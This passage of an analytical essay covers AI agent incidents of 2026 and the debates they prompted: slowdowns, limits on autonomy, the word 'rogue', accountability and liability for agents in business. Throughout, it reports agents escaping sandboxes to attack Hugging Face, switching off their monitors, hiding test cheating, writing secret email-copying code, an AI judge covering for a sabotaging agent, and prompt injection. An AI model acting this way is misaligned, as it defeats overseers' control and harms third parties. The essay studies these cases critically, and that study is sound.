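He also expects laboratories to change how they divide their work. By his estimate, Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. If a laboratory's budget stayed fixed, reversing its ratio would cut capability work by three quarters. Huang expects budgets to grow instead, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could increase tenfold. A laboratory that now uses 80 units of computing power for capability and 20 for evaluation would then use 80 and 200. Evaluation would take 71% of the total, but the laboratory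 would need 2.8 times as much computing power, and Nvidia would probably supply much of it.

Holding back unsafe products would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Huxiu's *黄仁勋接受纽约时报专访* (2026) reports that Klein also asked what happens if a laboratory can't tell whether its AI is safe. A company will only hold back a product if it knows there is a problem, and Anthropic took about three months to find its own incidents.

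Klein then raised the letter from AI employees, which describes intense competitive pressure on every company. Huang replied, "These are companies with agency." The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, since neither company waited for an agreement. Huang also said it was new to him that chief executives would want exemptions from antitrust and product liability law so they could slow down.

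### What a delay would cost

A slowdown would postpone benefits as well as risks. Altman told Fortune that he expects AI to greatly affect materials science, biotechnology and energy, and that it could eventually contribute to cures for all diseases. Huang says a slowdown could also delay safety tools. "AI is that monitor. So we should accelerate AI technology," he told Bloomberg.

The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* calls the benefits "largely speculative." That is a fair description of cures that don't exist yet, but the catastrophes that a slowdown is supposed to prevent are also speculative.

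Suppose that a year's delay causes 100,000 deaths because treatments arrive late. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay saves lives on balance only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of more than 0.00125 percentage points is enough. Somebody who worries about extinction can therefore justify a long delay even if they think extinction is very unlikely, which is why Huang disputes the probabilities.

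The example also overstates the case against a delay. Researchers could still use existing models if development of the most advanced ones slowed, so delaying those by a year might delay a treatment by much less than a year.

### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. Huang told Klein, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," and pointed out that Hinton once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists (Geo News, 2026). Huang says AI has since increased demand for radiologists because it lets hospitals handle more cases (董, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*).

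Huang is right that the 10% isn't a measurement. A weather forecaster can look back at 1,000 days when the forecast was a 10% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about 100 of them. Hinton has no such record for human extinction, and neither do the experts who gave probabilities in the Delphi study.

But Huang also told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. No experiment supports that figure either. Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before.

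ChatGPT has been available for about four years without a catastrophe, but that is too short a time to show that the annual risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same each year, r, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − r)⁴, which falls below 5% only when r is above 53%. By that standard, the record is consistent with an annual risk of zero, 10% or even 40%. The risk may also be changing as agents become more capable.

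Huang has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the risk being zero. At a G20 event in September, he said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm." A government can check whether a rule about sandboxes reduces breaches, but it can't check whether a speed limit on AI development has reduced the chance of extinction. This is a good reason to begin with measurable harms, but a weaker reason to ignore the others, because nobody can learn by trial and error from a harm that happens only once.

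### Other arguments against a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July that agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. In September he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay fits Huang's claim that companies can hold back their own products. Since Zuckerberg accepts some delays for safety, he disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether companies need to slow down together.

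At a conference in November, Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI, called the control of AI by a few laboratories the industry's biggest risk, according to Newcomer. He argued that a world with many moderately capable models, doing work such as insurance claims and accounting, would be safer because no single company or person could do outsized harm. His new company, River AI, sells businesses models that they can train further and run on their own hardware.

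A variety of models would reduce the risk that one faulty model disables a thousand companies on the same day. But if those companies all adapt the same downloadable model, they may still share its faults. Babuschkin's plan also makes a thousand companies responsible for containing their agents, and many will be less skilled at it than OpenAI. The worst single incident would probably be smaller, but small incidents could become more common.

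### Avoidable and acceptable

Altman supports slower frontier AI development but is more willing than Huang to tolerate everyday harm. In an interview with Politico's Decoded, published on October 4, he said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. His examples included hacks, scams and misuse, according to Exame's *Altman diz que o mundo deve aceitar 'coisas ruins' da IA* (2026).

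Altman made a narrower comment in Vanity Fair the next day, saying that society will have to accept some serious cyber incidents from open-source models, which anyone can download and run, in exchange for the freedom they offer (Infobae's *Hace cosas que no entendemos y no sabemos cómo detenerla* (2026)). Some reports, such as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*, attribute the Politico remark to Vanity Fair. In the Politico interview, Altman also said he does not accept "truly catastrophic" risks, such as a serious loss of control.

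Huang and Altman are partly answering different questions. An incident is avoidable if some precaution would have prevented it, and acceptable if the precaution's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. A country could avoid most road deaths with a speed limit of 10 mph, for example, but no government thinks the deaths justify one. So even if Huang is right that every incident was avoidable, some may have been acceptable, depending on the drawbacks of the precautions that would have prevented them.

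The drawbacks are small for a test in a sealed sandbox, and the two men seem to agree. When asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Altman told Fortune, "It all shouldn't happen."

The tradeoff is much worse for open-source models. Containment doesn't help when the person running the agent wants it to attack. For example, the operators of the Russian-language attack system that Google found had no reason to put theirs in a sandbox. The surest way to stop criminals from misusing a downloadable model is not to release it. Huang supports open models too, so he also has to accept some incidents or give up some openness, unless potential victims can block every attack.

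Altman compares AI with aviation, where planes still crash despite strict regulation. The comparison also shows a gap in Huang's reasoning, because investigators can find a preventable cause for every past crash and still be unable to prevent the next one, which may have a cause nobody has thought of.

The New Republic objects that executives have a financial interest in deciding which harms are worth accepting. In *Altman深度访谈*, 赵 reports that Altman agrees technology companies shouldn't set the limit alone and wants the political process to set it.

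### Whether the incidents stop

If faulty controls caused the incidents, fixing the controls should stop them. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards in the summer, but its agents switched off their monitors in October. Around the start of that month, according to the Greek news site Dnews, the company also disclosed that agents built on its platform had intruded on or harmed more than 100 organizations. The disclosure is weaker evidence against Huang's view than the October cases, because many of those intrusions may have happened before OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards. The company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to find out.

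Huang's supporters can reply that the controls were still incomplete. This is a fair answer for what happened in October, since a monitor that an agent can switch off has an obvious fault, and Nvidia had released its platform only five days before the first of those cases. But if supporters explain every new incident this way, no incident could ever count against their view. They would need to say in advance which controls are enough, and then count the incidents that occur under them.

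Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that would take. It found six breaches in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If the breach rate had not changed, the chance of seeing no breach in n further runs would be roughly e^(−n/23,500), which falls below 5% after about 70,000 runs. A company with that many clean runs would have decent evidence that its new controls work. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million clean runs. Both run counts are probably too low, because four of the six breaches came from the same flawed test and were hardly independent.

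The company would also have to monitor equally closely before and after the change. Better monitoring finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed, so reported incidents could rise while the true number falls. If the company stopped monitoring, it would report few or no incidents, however many occurred.

Huang said he would change his mind if laboratories proved unable to contain their experiments at all, but he didn't say how many failures would show this. He also promised to stop supplying developers of unsafe AI, but SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI* points out that it is unclear how Nvidia would recognize such AI.

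## The view that autonomy should be limited and companies held responsible

Amodei and Huang disagree about how fast companies should develop agents, but neither proposes a permanent limit on how much an agent may do alone. Other critics do, claiming that the risk to people grows as people give up more control, so developers shouldn't build some kinds of agent at all. Many critics also claim that an agent's actions are the actions of the company that built and released it.

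A person can hold one of these views without the other. For example, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, but expresses cautious optimism that better methods of control can keep up with more capable agents.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argued in February 2025 that the autonomy of AI agents should be limited. They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and listed 14 values that agents might serve or threaten. For each value, they asked how the benefits and risks change as autonomy increases along their five-level scale, from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs new code.

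| As autonomy increases | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk grows | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security | An agent connected to a bank account could empty it |
| Risk exists at every level and grows | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | One false answer leads to a series of wrong actions |
| Benefits and risks both grow | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance | An agent gets more done, but its mistakes take longer to find |
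| Benefits and risks both grow, and some risk exists at every level | Equity, sustainability | An agent finds new ways to cut emissions, but its model also causes some |

By this count, nine values become riskier with autonomy, five are mixed, and none simply improves. These are judgments rather than measurements, and nobody weighed the values against each other. Some labels are also debatable. For instance, the paper marks humanlikeness as a growing risk, but its text describes the risk only as present at every level.

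Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety. Actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and developers can't check every combination in advance. An agent that uses the same interface as a person can also delete files or spend money without triggering an alert, and all of these risks grow when people trust agents too much.

They oppose only the top level of the scale, where an agent writes and runs its own code and could create a breach that no developer foresaw. At the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.

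The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which seems too strong, since its own appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit. A better argument is that the last increase in autonomy adds little benefit. A multi-step agent can already use tools that people have chosen to search for a flight, book it and confirm it. Letting it run any program might make it somewhat more useful, but would remove the last control people have over it.

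Supporters of full autonomy reply that artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should still keep some control over any such system. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people checked the warning against other systems.

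The paper recommends that developers adopt a common scale of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and find methods to verify that an agent can't get around the limits people set.

### How the argument stands after 2026

Seventeen months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack supports the paper's warning that agents can override the limits on them, but it also shows that it is hard to tell which agents are fully autonomous. OpenAI intended to keep each agent inside a sandbox, so by design these agents were not fully autonomous. They became more or less fully autonomous when the containment failed. A rule against building fully autonomous agents would not have stopped OpenAI from building these.

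The scale also leaves out permissions. The PocketOS agent needed no new capabilities to delete a company's database because its login allowed it to. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the physicists and engineers who run supercomputers face the same problem. He argues that controls should depend on what an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. By that standard, a less capable model whose changes wait for review may be safer than a more capable one with direct access.

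The recommendation about verification has held up best. AI as Normal Technology argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents is still unsolved. If that is right, the most useful limit is that a company shouldn't give an agent more autonomy than it can show its controls will contain.

### Whether an agent can go "rogue"

News reports often described the agents in these incidents as "rogue." Scientific American points out that the word suggests rebellion or malice. Critics object that it attributes motives to software and shifts blame away from the developer. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," the social scientist Hannes Cools said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Ahmed (2026) adds in *‘Going rogue’* that the word is convenient for AI companies, because humans seem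 less responsible if the public thinks agents act on their own.

In September, the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. The AP advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and who could be affected. Following this advice would improve most stories about AI, even if the word "rogue" were harmless.

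Some critics deny that the agents broke any rules. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, writes that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something prohibited. He concludes that OpenAI probably hadn't forbidden its agents from getting into Australian and American government databases, as they did in the cases he discusses. His evidence is weak because it rests largely on the wording of a post by Sam Altman. He made a similar argument about the July attack in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), saying the agents "were not properly restricted." Their containment was inadequate, but their instructions did set limits, which some agents knowingly exceeded.

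Defenders of goal-directed language reply that it is often the best way to predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. For example, it is useful for someone playing against a chess computer to assume that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen. This assumption works whether or not the computer has any experiences.

A claim about an agent's goal is also more than a figure of speech, because it can turn out to be wrong. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, first thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the investigation changed her mind. Her first explanation and METR's final one predict different behavior, so the agents' records could help decide between them.

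Attributing a goal to an agent doesn't excuse its developer. If a dog steals a sandwich, the dog wanted the sandwich, but its owner may still be at fault for not using a leash. The danger doesn't depend on consciousness either. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that agents act of their own volition, but says that software needn't be self-aware to do "terrible damage." Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control, which also doesn't mention motives.

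Goal-directed language misleads when people use it to fill a gap in the evidence. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, but isn't sure. Saying that the agent wanted to spy on someone would go beyond the evidence. In a case like this, it is better to describe what the agent did without claiming to know its goal.

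The word "rogue" is also too broad. Thorbecke finds people using it both for an agent that overspent on a dozen eggs and for agents that infiltrated government health websites. Rowan Howard-Jones, who co-wrote the report on the agents running on Tencent's cloud, told her that rogue behavior roughly means an agent acting outside the bounds of its task, often by using third-party sites.

This working definition is useful because an investigator can compare the agent's actions with its authorized scope without guessing at motives. But it is broad enough to cover both the eggs and the websites, so it doesn't measure how serious a case is. It also depends on clear bounds, which users often fail to set.

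In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez suggest "feral" instead, meaning something once tame that slipped out of control, like the goats that destroyed the vegetation on islands where people had brought them. The word at least implies that people had a part in what happened. But it still compares software to an animal, and "acted outside its authorized scope" is clearer than either term.

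### What an agent has to lose

People often delegate to each other without checking every step. DeBardeleben thinks they can do so partly because workers who misuse authority may lose their job, professional license or reputation, and knowing this beforehand makes them more careful. An AI agent has no career to protect. If it causes harm, engineers may retrain it or shut it down, but the consequences fall on the people and companies around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

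His main example is an agent told to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing on a supercomputer. The agent could loosen the accuracy the program requires or remove the check that reports a problem. Either change might let the program finish, but would hide evidence that the physics is wrong. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their career.

A simple formula shows why such a risk matters. Suppose that a shortcut saves a worker effort worth b, that the chance of getting caught is q, and that getting caught costs the worker L. The shortcut is worth taking only if

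b > q × L

If a worker would gain $100 (b) by doing a job badly, but has a 5% chance (q) of being caught and losing $50,000 (L), the expected loss is $2,500, so a worker who cares only about money will do the job properly. Weak supervision is enough because the worker has so much to lose. For an agent, L is zero in DeBardeleben's sense, so the same 5% chance of being caught does not deter it.

One objection is that training can serve the same purpose as deterrence. If a developer penalizes every shortcut it catches during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to avoid shortcuts, and that tendency will remain after release. DeBardeleben agrees that training improves behavior, but regards it as engineering rather than accountability. The difference matters most in situations the developer didn't foresee. A scientist can work out that a new kind of cheating would still lead to dismissal,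 and has a reason to care about that, whereas a model may have learned to avoid only the kinds that were penalized in training.

In the Hugging Face attack, however, some agents did respond to the prospect of being failed for cheating, but they tried to hide the cheating rather than stop. DeBardeleben sees a similar danger in giving agents something to lose, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

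Another objection is that the law already deals with machines that can't be punished. The people and companies that design and use an autopilot are accountable for it. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, but points out that liability usually comes after the harm, and that it has to influence the company early enough to change what the agent can do.

Holding a company responsible for harm can give it a reason to prevent that harm if it expects to pay. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year and take a harmful shortcut in one of every 10,000. If each of the 100 resulting incidents would cost the company $50,000, it has good reason to spend up to $5 million on preventing them. But if the victims can trace only five of the incidents to the company, it expects to pay $250,000 and has much less reason to act. Holding companies responsible therefore depends on outsiders being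 able to find out what agents did. Howard-Jones wants companies to agree on a common set of facts to disclose after every incident, which would help.

DeBardeleben recommends that companies use separate processes to propose an action, review it, and later check the records for signs that the agent is gradually acquiring more authority. The reviewer needs different information or a different task, because a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake. He cites a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report it because the judge shared the objection. He presents no experiment showing that his arrangement works better, and claims only that more things would have to go wrong before a harmful action passed unnoticed.

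### When a person is too slow to approve

Human approval is a poor safeguard when an agent has to act within seconds, most obviously in computer security. After the attack on Hugging Face, its co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote in a post quoted by NPR that defenders need access to powerful models "within hours or even minutes." Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that defending against attacks by agents will require agents too. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also warns that defensive agents may act outside their expected limits.

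Suppose a security agent at a bank sees a suspicious login at 3 a.m. There is a chance p that it is an attack. Waiting for a person would allow extra damage D if it is, while acting at once would cause damage W if it isn't. Acting at once is better on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × W

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a threat is real and will cause $50,000 in damage if the agent waits, and a 90% chance that it is a false alarm. Waiting costs $5,000 on average. If locking the account in a false alarm would cost a legitimate customer $2,000, locking it costs $1,800 on average, so the agent should act. If erasing a server in a false alarm would cost $1 million, erasing it costs $900,000 on average, so the agent should wait.

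People can therefore decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone. The bank might let its agent lock accounts but not erase anything, and have someone review the locked accounts in the morning. This is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' position, because people still determine which tools exist. The bank can also still be held responsible, since it chose the permitted actions, even though nobody approved the one the agent took at 3 a.m.

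The view is harder to justify if the attacker uses a method nobody has seen before. The defending agent may need to write and run a new program within minutes, which counts as full autonomy in the five-level table. A limit based on the paper's narrower definition, which covers only agents that run code beyond predefined constraints, would allow this as long as the program could affect only the bank's own systems and the bank could undo its effects. Supporters of a limit probably have to accept the narrower definition or give up a useful defense.

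In some emergencies, the only effective action will be irreversible and no person will be able to respond in time. The limit has a real drawback in these cases, and its supporters should admit it. The missile warning of 1980 is the best example of why they might accept it, because people had only minutes to decide, and those who took time to check were right.

### When several parties caused the harm

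Suppose a travel company's agent holds seats on 40 flights while it decides on the best way to Chicago. The airline turns other passengers away and loses $6,000. The developer had trained the model to be very persistent, the travel company had set no limit on reservations, and the traveler had typed, "Get me there, whatever it takes."

If all three parties were necessary for the harm, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without the other two. By the same reasoning, each caused all of it, so the shares add up to 300%, and causation alone can't determine how to divide the $6,000. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls the result "accountability laundering," a shell game in which designer, deployer, business client and user all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible (quoted in Ahmed).

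Responsibility is better judged by who could have prevented the harm most easily. The traveler had almost no control over how the agent worked and couldn't have guessed that it would reserve 40 seats. The travel company could have limited it to two or three. The developer could have tested for this kind of persistence, and its fix would have protected every company that used the model. Both companies seem to bear much more responsibility than the traveler, although contract and tort law may divide the costs differently.

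Supporters of company responsibility disagree about which company should be responsible. DeBardeleben places responsibility first on the deployer, because the model is only one component of a system that the deployer set up. AI as Normal Technology argues that AI companies should be liable. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show this disagreement clearly, because OpenAI had both trained the models and deployed them.

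In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos, used several invented identities to press a volunteer to accept the code. The volunteer refused, and the institute's own security alert first drew attention to the agent. Anthropic had built the model, but the institute was running it and was best placed to contain it. Holding Anthropic alone responsible for the agent's conduct would ignore the institute's part in it and give testers less reason to be careful.

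In a more extreme case, there may be nobody to hold responsible. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center predicts that many agents will eventually act without anyone controlling them or answering for them. To shut one down, the authorities would have to trace the harm to it, find the computers it runs on, and have the power to turn them off, which they may lack if the computers are abroad. Most of the agents in the major incidents of 2026 did turn out to belong to somebody, but even OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents at Hugging Face. Companies could make agents easier to trace by recording, before an agent starts work, who is running it and who can stop it.

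## The view of companies that use agents in their business

Many companies that use agents see them as a source of savings and losses that they can estimate for each task, rather than as a coming catastrophe or a solved problem. A retailer, for example, seldom has to decide how fast AI should advance, but it does have to decide whether its agent may pay refunds without human approval.

In *Artificial intelligence on trial*, Loughran and Jones explain this view from the insurance side. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, it will spread slowly, companies will learn how safe it is along the way, and courts will probably make those who profit from it pay for the harm. They work for Moody's, which sells risk analysis to insurers, so this future would also suit their customers.

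After the breaches of summer 2026, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advised business readers to ask what an agent might do once connected to their systems and how quickly they could stop it.

### How many companies use agents

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their employers between May 4 and June 8, 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

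McKinsey counted only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, not simple chatbots. But it counted an organization as scaling agents even if it did so in only one business function, so the 40% includes companies that use them only in IT. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI. The survey ended a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's plans.

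Profits have lagged behind adoption. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI of any kind, about the same share as in 2025. About one in ten said costs had limited their organization's use of agents.

### What holds companies back

Executives often say they don't know who would answer for an agent's mistake. At a Fortune event in December 2025, Chandhu Nair of the home improvement chain Lowe's said that deploying agents was "almost like hiring a whole bunch of people without an HR function." He added that when something goes wrong, it is hard to trace who was responsible. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) also quotes Rakesh Jain of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, who wants doctors to validate everything before anyone acts on an agent's advice. Dev Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells security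 software, had met executives from 180 companies and called security and governance the main obstacle.

Much of the survey evidence also comes from an interested party, Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI and pays the Harris Poll to question executives. In Dataiku (2025), 52% of more than 800 data executives had delayed or blocked an agent because they couldn't explain its decisions. In Dataiku's *7 career making ai decisions for cios in 2026* (2026), 85% of chief information officers (CIOs) said this kind of problem had delayed or stopped AI projects. The two figures don't show a trend, because the second survey asked different people and covered all AI projects, not just agents.

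The headline of Cawley (2026), *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, comes from Dataiku's next survey. According to Wprost's *„AI-Agent sprawl”*, 53% of British CIOs said an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries surveyed. Wprost also points out that the findings suit Dataiku's products.

The survey's wording was much milder than "gone rogue". According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, the survey covered agents that "violated business intent, policy or expectations" while operating within their technical parameters. These agents had the necessary permissions but did something the company hadn't wanted or expected, which could include offering an overly generous discount or exposing medical records. Another 48% of CIOs worldwide said they had caught such an agent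 before it had any effect.

The British figure is also imprecise. Báo Mới's *81% doanh nghiệp mất kiểm soát các Agent AI* reports that 685 CIOs answered the survey online between July 9 and 29. If each country supplied an equal share, about 86 of them were British, and sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 42% and 64%.

Other answers raise doubts about whether companies price agents task by task. Only 28% of the CIOs said they consistently measured both the performance and the business results of all their agents. Yet 87% said their chief executive had told them their job depended on results from AI. An executive under that pressure may deploy an agent before working out its costs.

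### One decision in numbers

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month (the numbers here are invented). It saves $4 of staff time on each, or $40,000 in total. In 0.5% of cases it wrongly pays out $300, which costs $15,000. The retailer is $25,000 better off each month, so it should use the agent.

Now add a rare failure in which the agent pays out $1 million before anyone notices. If q is the chance of this happening in a given month, the average monthly result is

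$25,000 − $1,000,000 × q

The agent breaks even when q is 2.5%, or one such month in 40. On average, it earns $15,000 a month when q is 1% and loses $25,000 a month when q is 5%.

The retailer will have trouble finding out which of these is true. Even if the risk of the big loss is 5% a month, the chance of avoiding it for a whole year is 0.95¹², or 54%. The retailer would then have gained $300,000 and might well give the agent more work, although at that rate the agent loses money on average. A retailer with $600,000 in the bank might refuse the agent even at 1%, when it makes money on average, because one bad month would bankrupt the retailer.

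A payment limit can make the rare loss much smaller, but it has to cap total spending as well as each payment. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that should buy ten chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 without any single purchase exceeding $100.

Suppose the retailer's payment software stops the agent after $30,000 of refunds in a day. For the table, suppose also that the rare failure has a 5% chance of happening each month, that having a person check a refund costs $5, and that checking the 1,000 refunds a month that exceed $200 prevents $10,000 of the wrong payments.

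| Arrangement | Staff time saved | Wrong refunds | Rare loss, on average | Checking | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $40,000 | −$15,000 | −$50,000 | $0 | −$25,000 |
| Daily limit | $40,000 | −$15,000 | −$1,500 | $0 | $23,500 |
| Daily limit, and a person approves refunds over $200 | $40,000 | −$5,000 | −$1,500 | −$5,000 | $28,500 |
| A person approves every refund | $40,000 | $0 at best | $0 at best | −$50,000 | −$10,000 at best |

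The daily limit helps more than a better model would. Without the limit, a model that made half as many errors of each kind would earn $7,500 a month. Approval helps only if the reviewers check carefully. If they approve every large refund out of habit, the third arrangement earns $18,500, less than the limit alone.

The limit also depends on somebody stopping the agent within a day. In the Dataiku survey, 68% of British CIOs said that finding and stopping a misbehaving agent would take longer than that. After two days the retailer could have lost $60,000, which is still far less than $1 million.

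### A register of risks

One manager can't remember everything that could go wrong with a company's hundreds of agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a risk register, a standard list of these risks. The paper's framework comes partly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

Each entry in the register describes the part of the system where the risk begins, how that part fails, and the harm that follows. The failure can come from the agent, from an outsider who manipulates it, or from a faulty tool. For the refund agent, the entries might include a loop that pays the same customer repeatedly, a customer's message containing a prompt injection, and a payment tool that doesn't check whether the customer bought anything. The company then assigns controls to each risk, some of them mandatory, and decides whether it can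 accept the risk that remains.

Khoo and colleagues suggest limiting a company's risk register to risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the register manageable, but a company following the advice in early 2026 would probably have left out the risk of isolated agents setting up a message board and attacking a stranger. A register also can't cover agents that the company doesn't know about, and 84% of the CIOs in the Dataiku survey said employees were creating agents faster than the IT department could govern them.

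### What the provider owes

If the refund agent loses $1 million, the retailer will first look at its contract with the company that sold it the agent. Such contracts often cap damages. If the cap equals a year's fees of $60,000, the retailer bears at least $940,000 itself.

A company that uses an AI agent may get little protection from its contract with the provider. The American law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), describes a major provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* warns that a customer may even have agreed to reimburse the provider for some third-party claims.

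Mayer Brown, another American firm, expects customers to argue that the cap doesn't apply to an error like the thousand chairs because such an error is gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. The law on this isn't settled, and the provider could reply that a sensible customer would have set a spending limit.

### Claims by people outside the contract

A contract between the retailer and its provider doesn't bind the people whom the agent harms. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) makes this point about indemnities, in which a provider promises to reimburse a business customer that gets sued. The injured person never signed the agreement, so they can still sue the business.

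In the United States, someone harmed by a company's agent may have trouble using computer crime law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorization, and the company may not have known what its agent was doing. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but the injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have said that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorized actions that harm third parties. These warnings will make it harder for a company that deploys agents to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

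The table separates what the law already says from what is still undecided.

| Rule or case | Jurisdiction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act: a program can make a binding contract that no person reviewed | Nearly every US state | Law in force |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*: an airline had to honor what its chatbot told a customer | Canada | A tribunal ruled for the customer in 2024; US courts need not follow it |
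| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*: can an AI chatbot be a defective product? | Federal court in Florida | A judge let the claims proceed in 2025; the parties settled in January 2026, so there is no precedent |
| *Mobley v. Workday*: can the maker of hiring software be liable for discrimination? | Federal court in California | In June 2026 the court let much of the case continue; it has not found Workday liable |
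| AI Agent Accountability Act: civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | US Congress | A bill that two senators announced on October 1, 2026 |

Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with the Canadian tribunal. The firm also cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, a company can't escape responsibility by saying its agent acted alone.

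Providers' terms of service may not protect them from liability. Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, reports that a senior New York state enforcement attorney warned at a banking event of possible product liability suits over agents that mishandle users' money, though courts don't have to adopt that view.

### Proving which company caused the failure

Even where the law is clear, there may be too little evidence to establish what went wrong. Observer describes a hypothetical patient who receives the wrong medicine after one agent helped with the diagnosis, another wrote the prescription and a third dispensed it. Each company has a record of what its own system did, but no record shows what the agents passed to each other. The patient then blames whichever company they know was involved.

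The same problem could arise with the refunds. If a fraudster hid a prompt injection in a complaint and the agent paid out, the retailer could blame the provider for a model that followed the hidden instructions, while the provider could say the retailer should have limited payments. Mayer Brown expects the outcome of disputes like this to depend on the contract, the design and training of the model, the deployer's own changes and instructions, and what other companies in the industry normally do.

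An expert could run the agent again on the same complaint to see how often it pays out. But the provider may have updated the model since, and Mondaq says that customers often have limited access to information about how the system works. A deployer can negotiate for that access and keep its own records before anything goes wrong. According to Wprost, only 49% of the British companies could reconstruct what an agent had done after it broke the rules.

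### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn a rare loss of $1 million into a regular premium that a company can easily include in its calculations. Until recently, many policies covered AI losses without mentioning AI, which National Law Review's *Client Alert* calls "silent AI" coverage. Insurers are now deciding which of those losses to keep covering.

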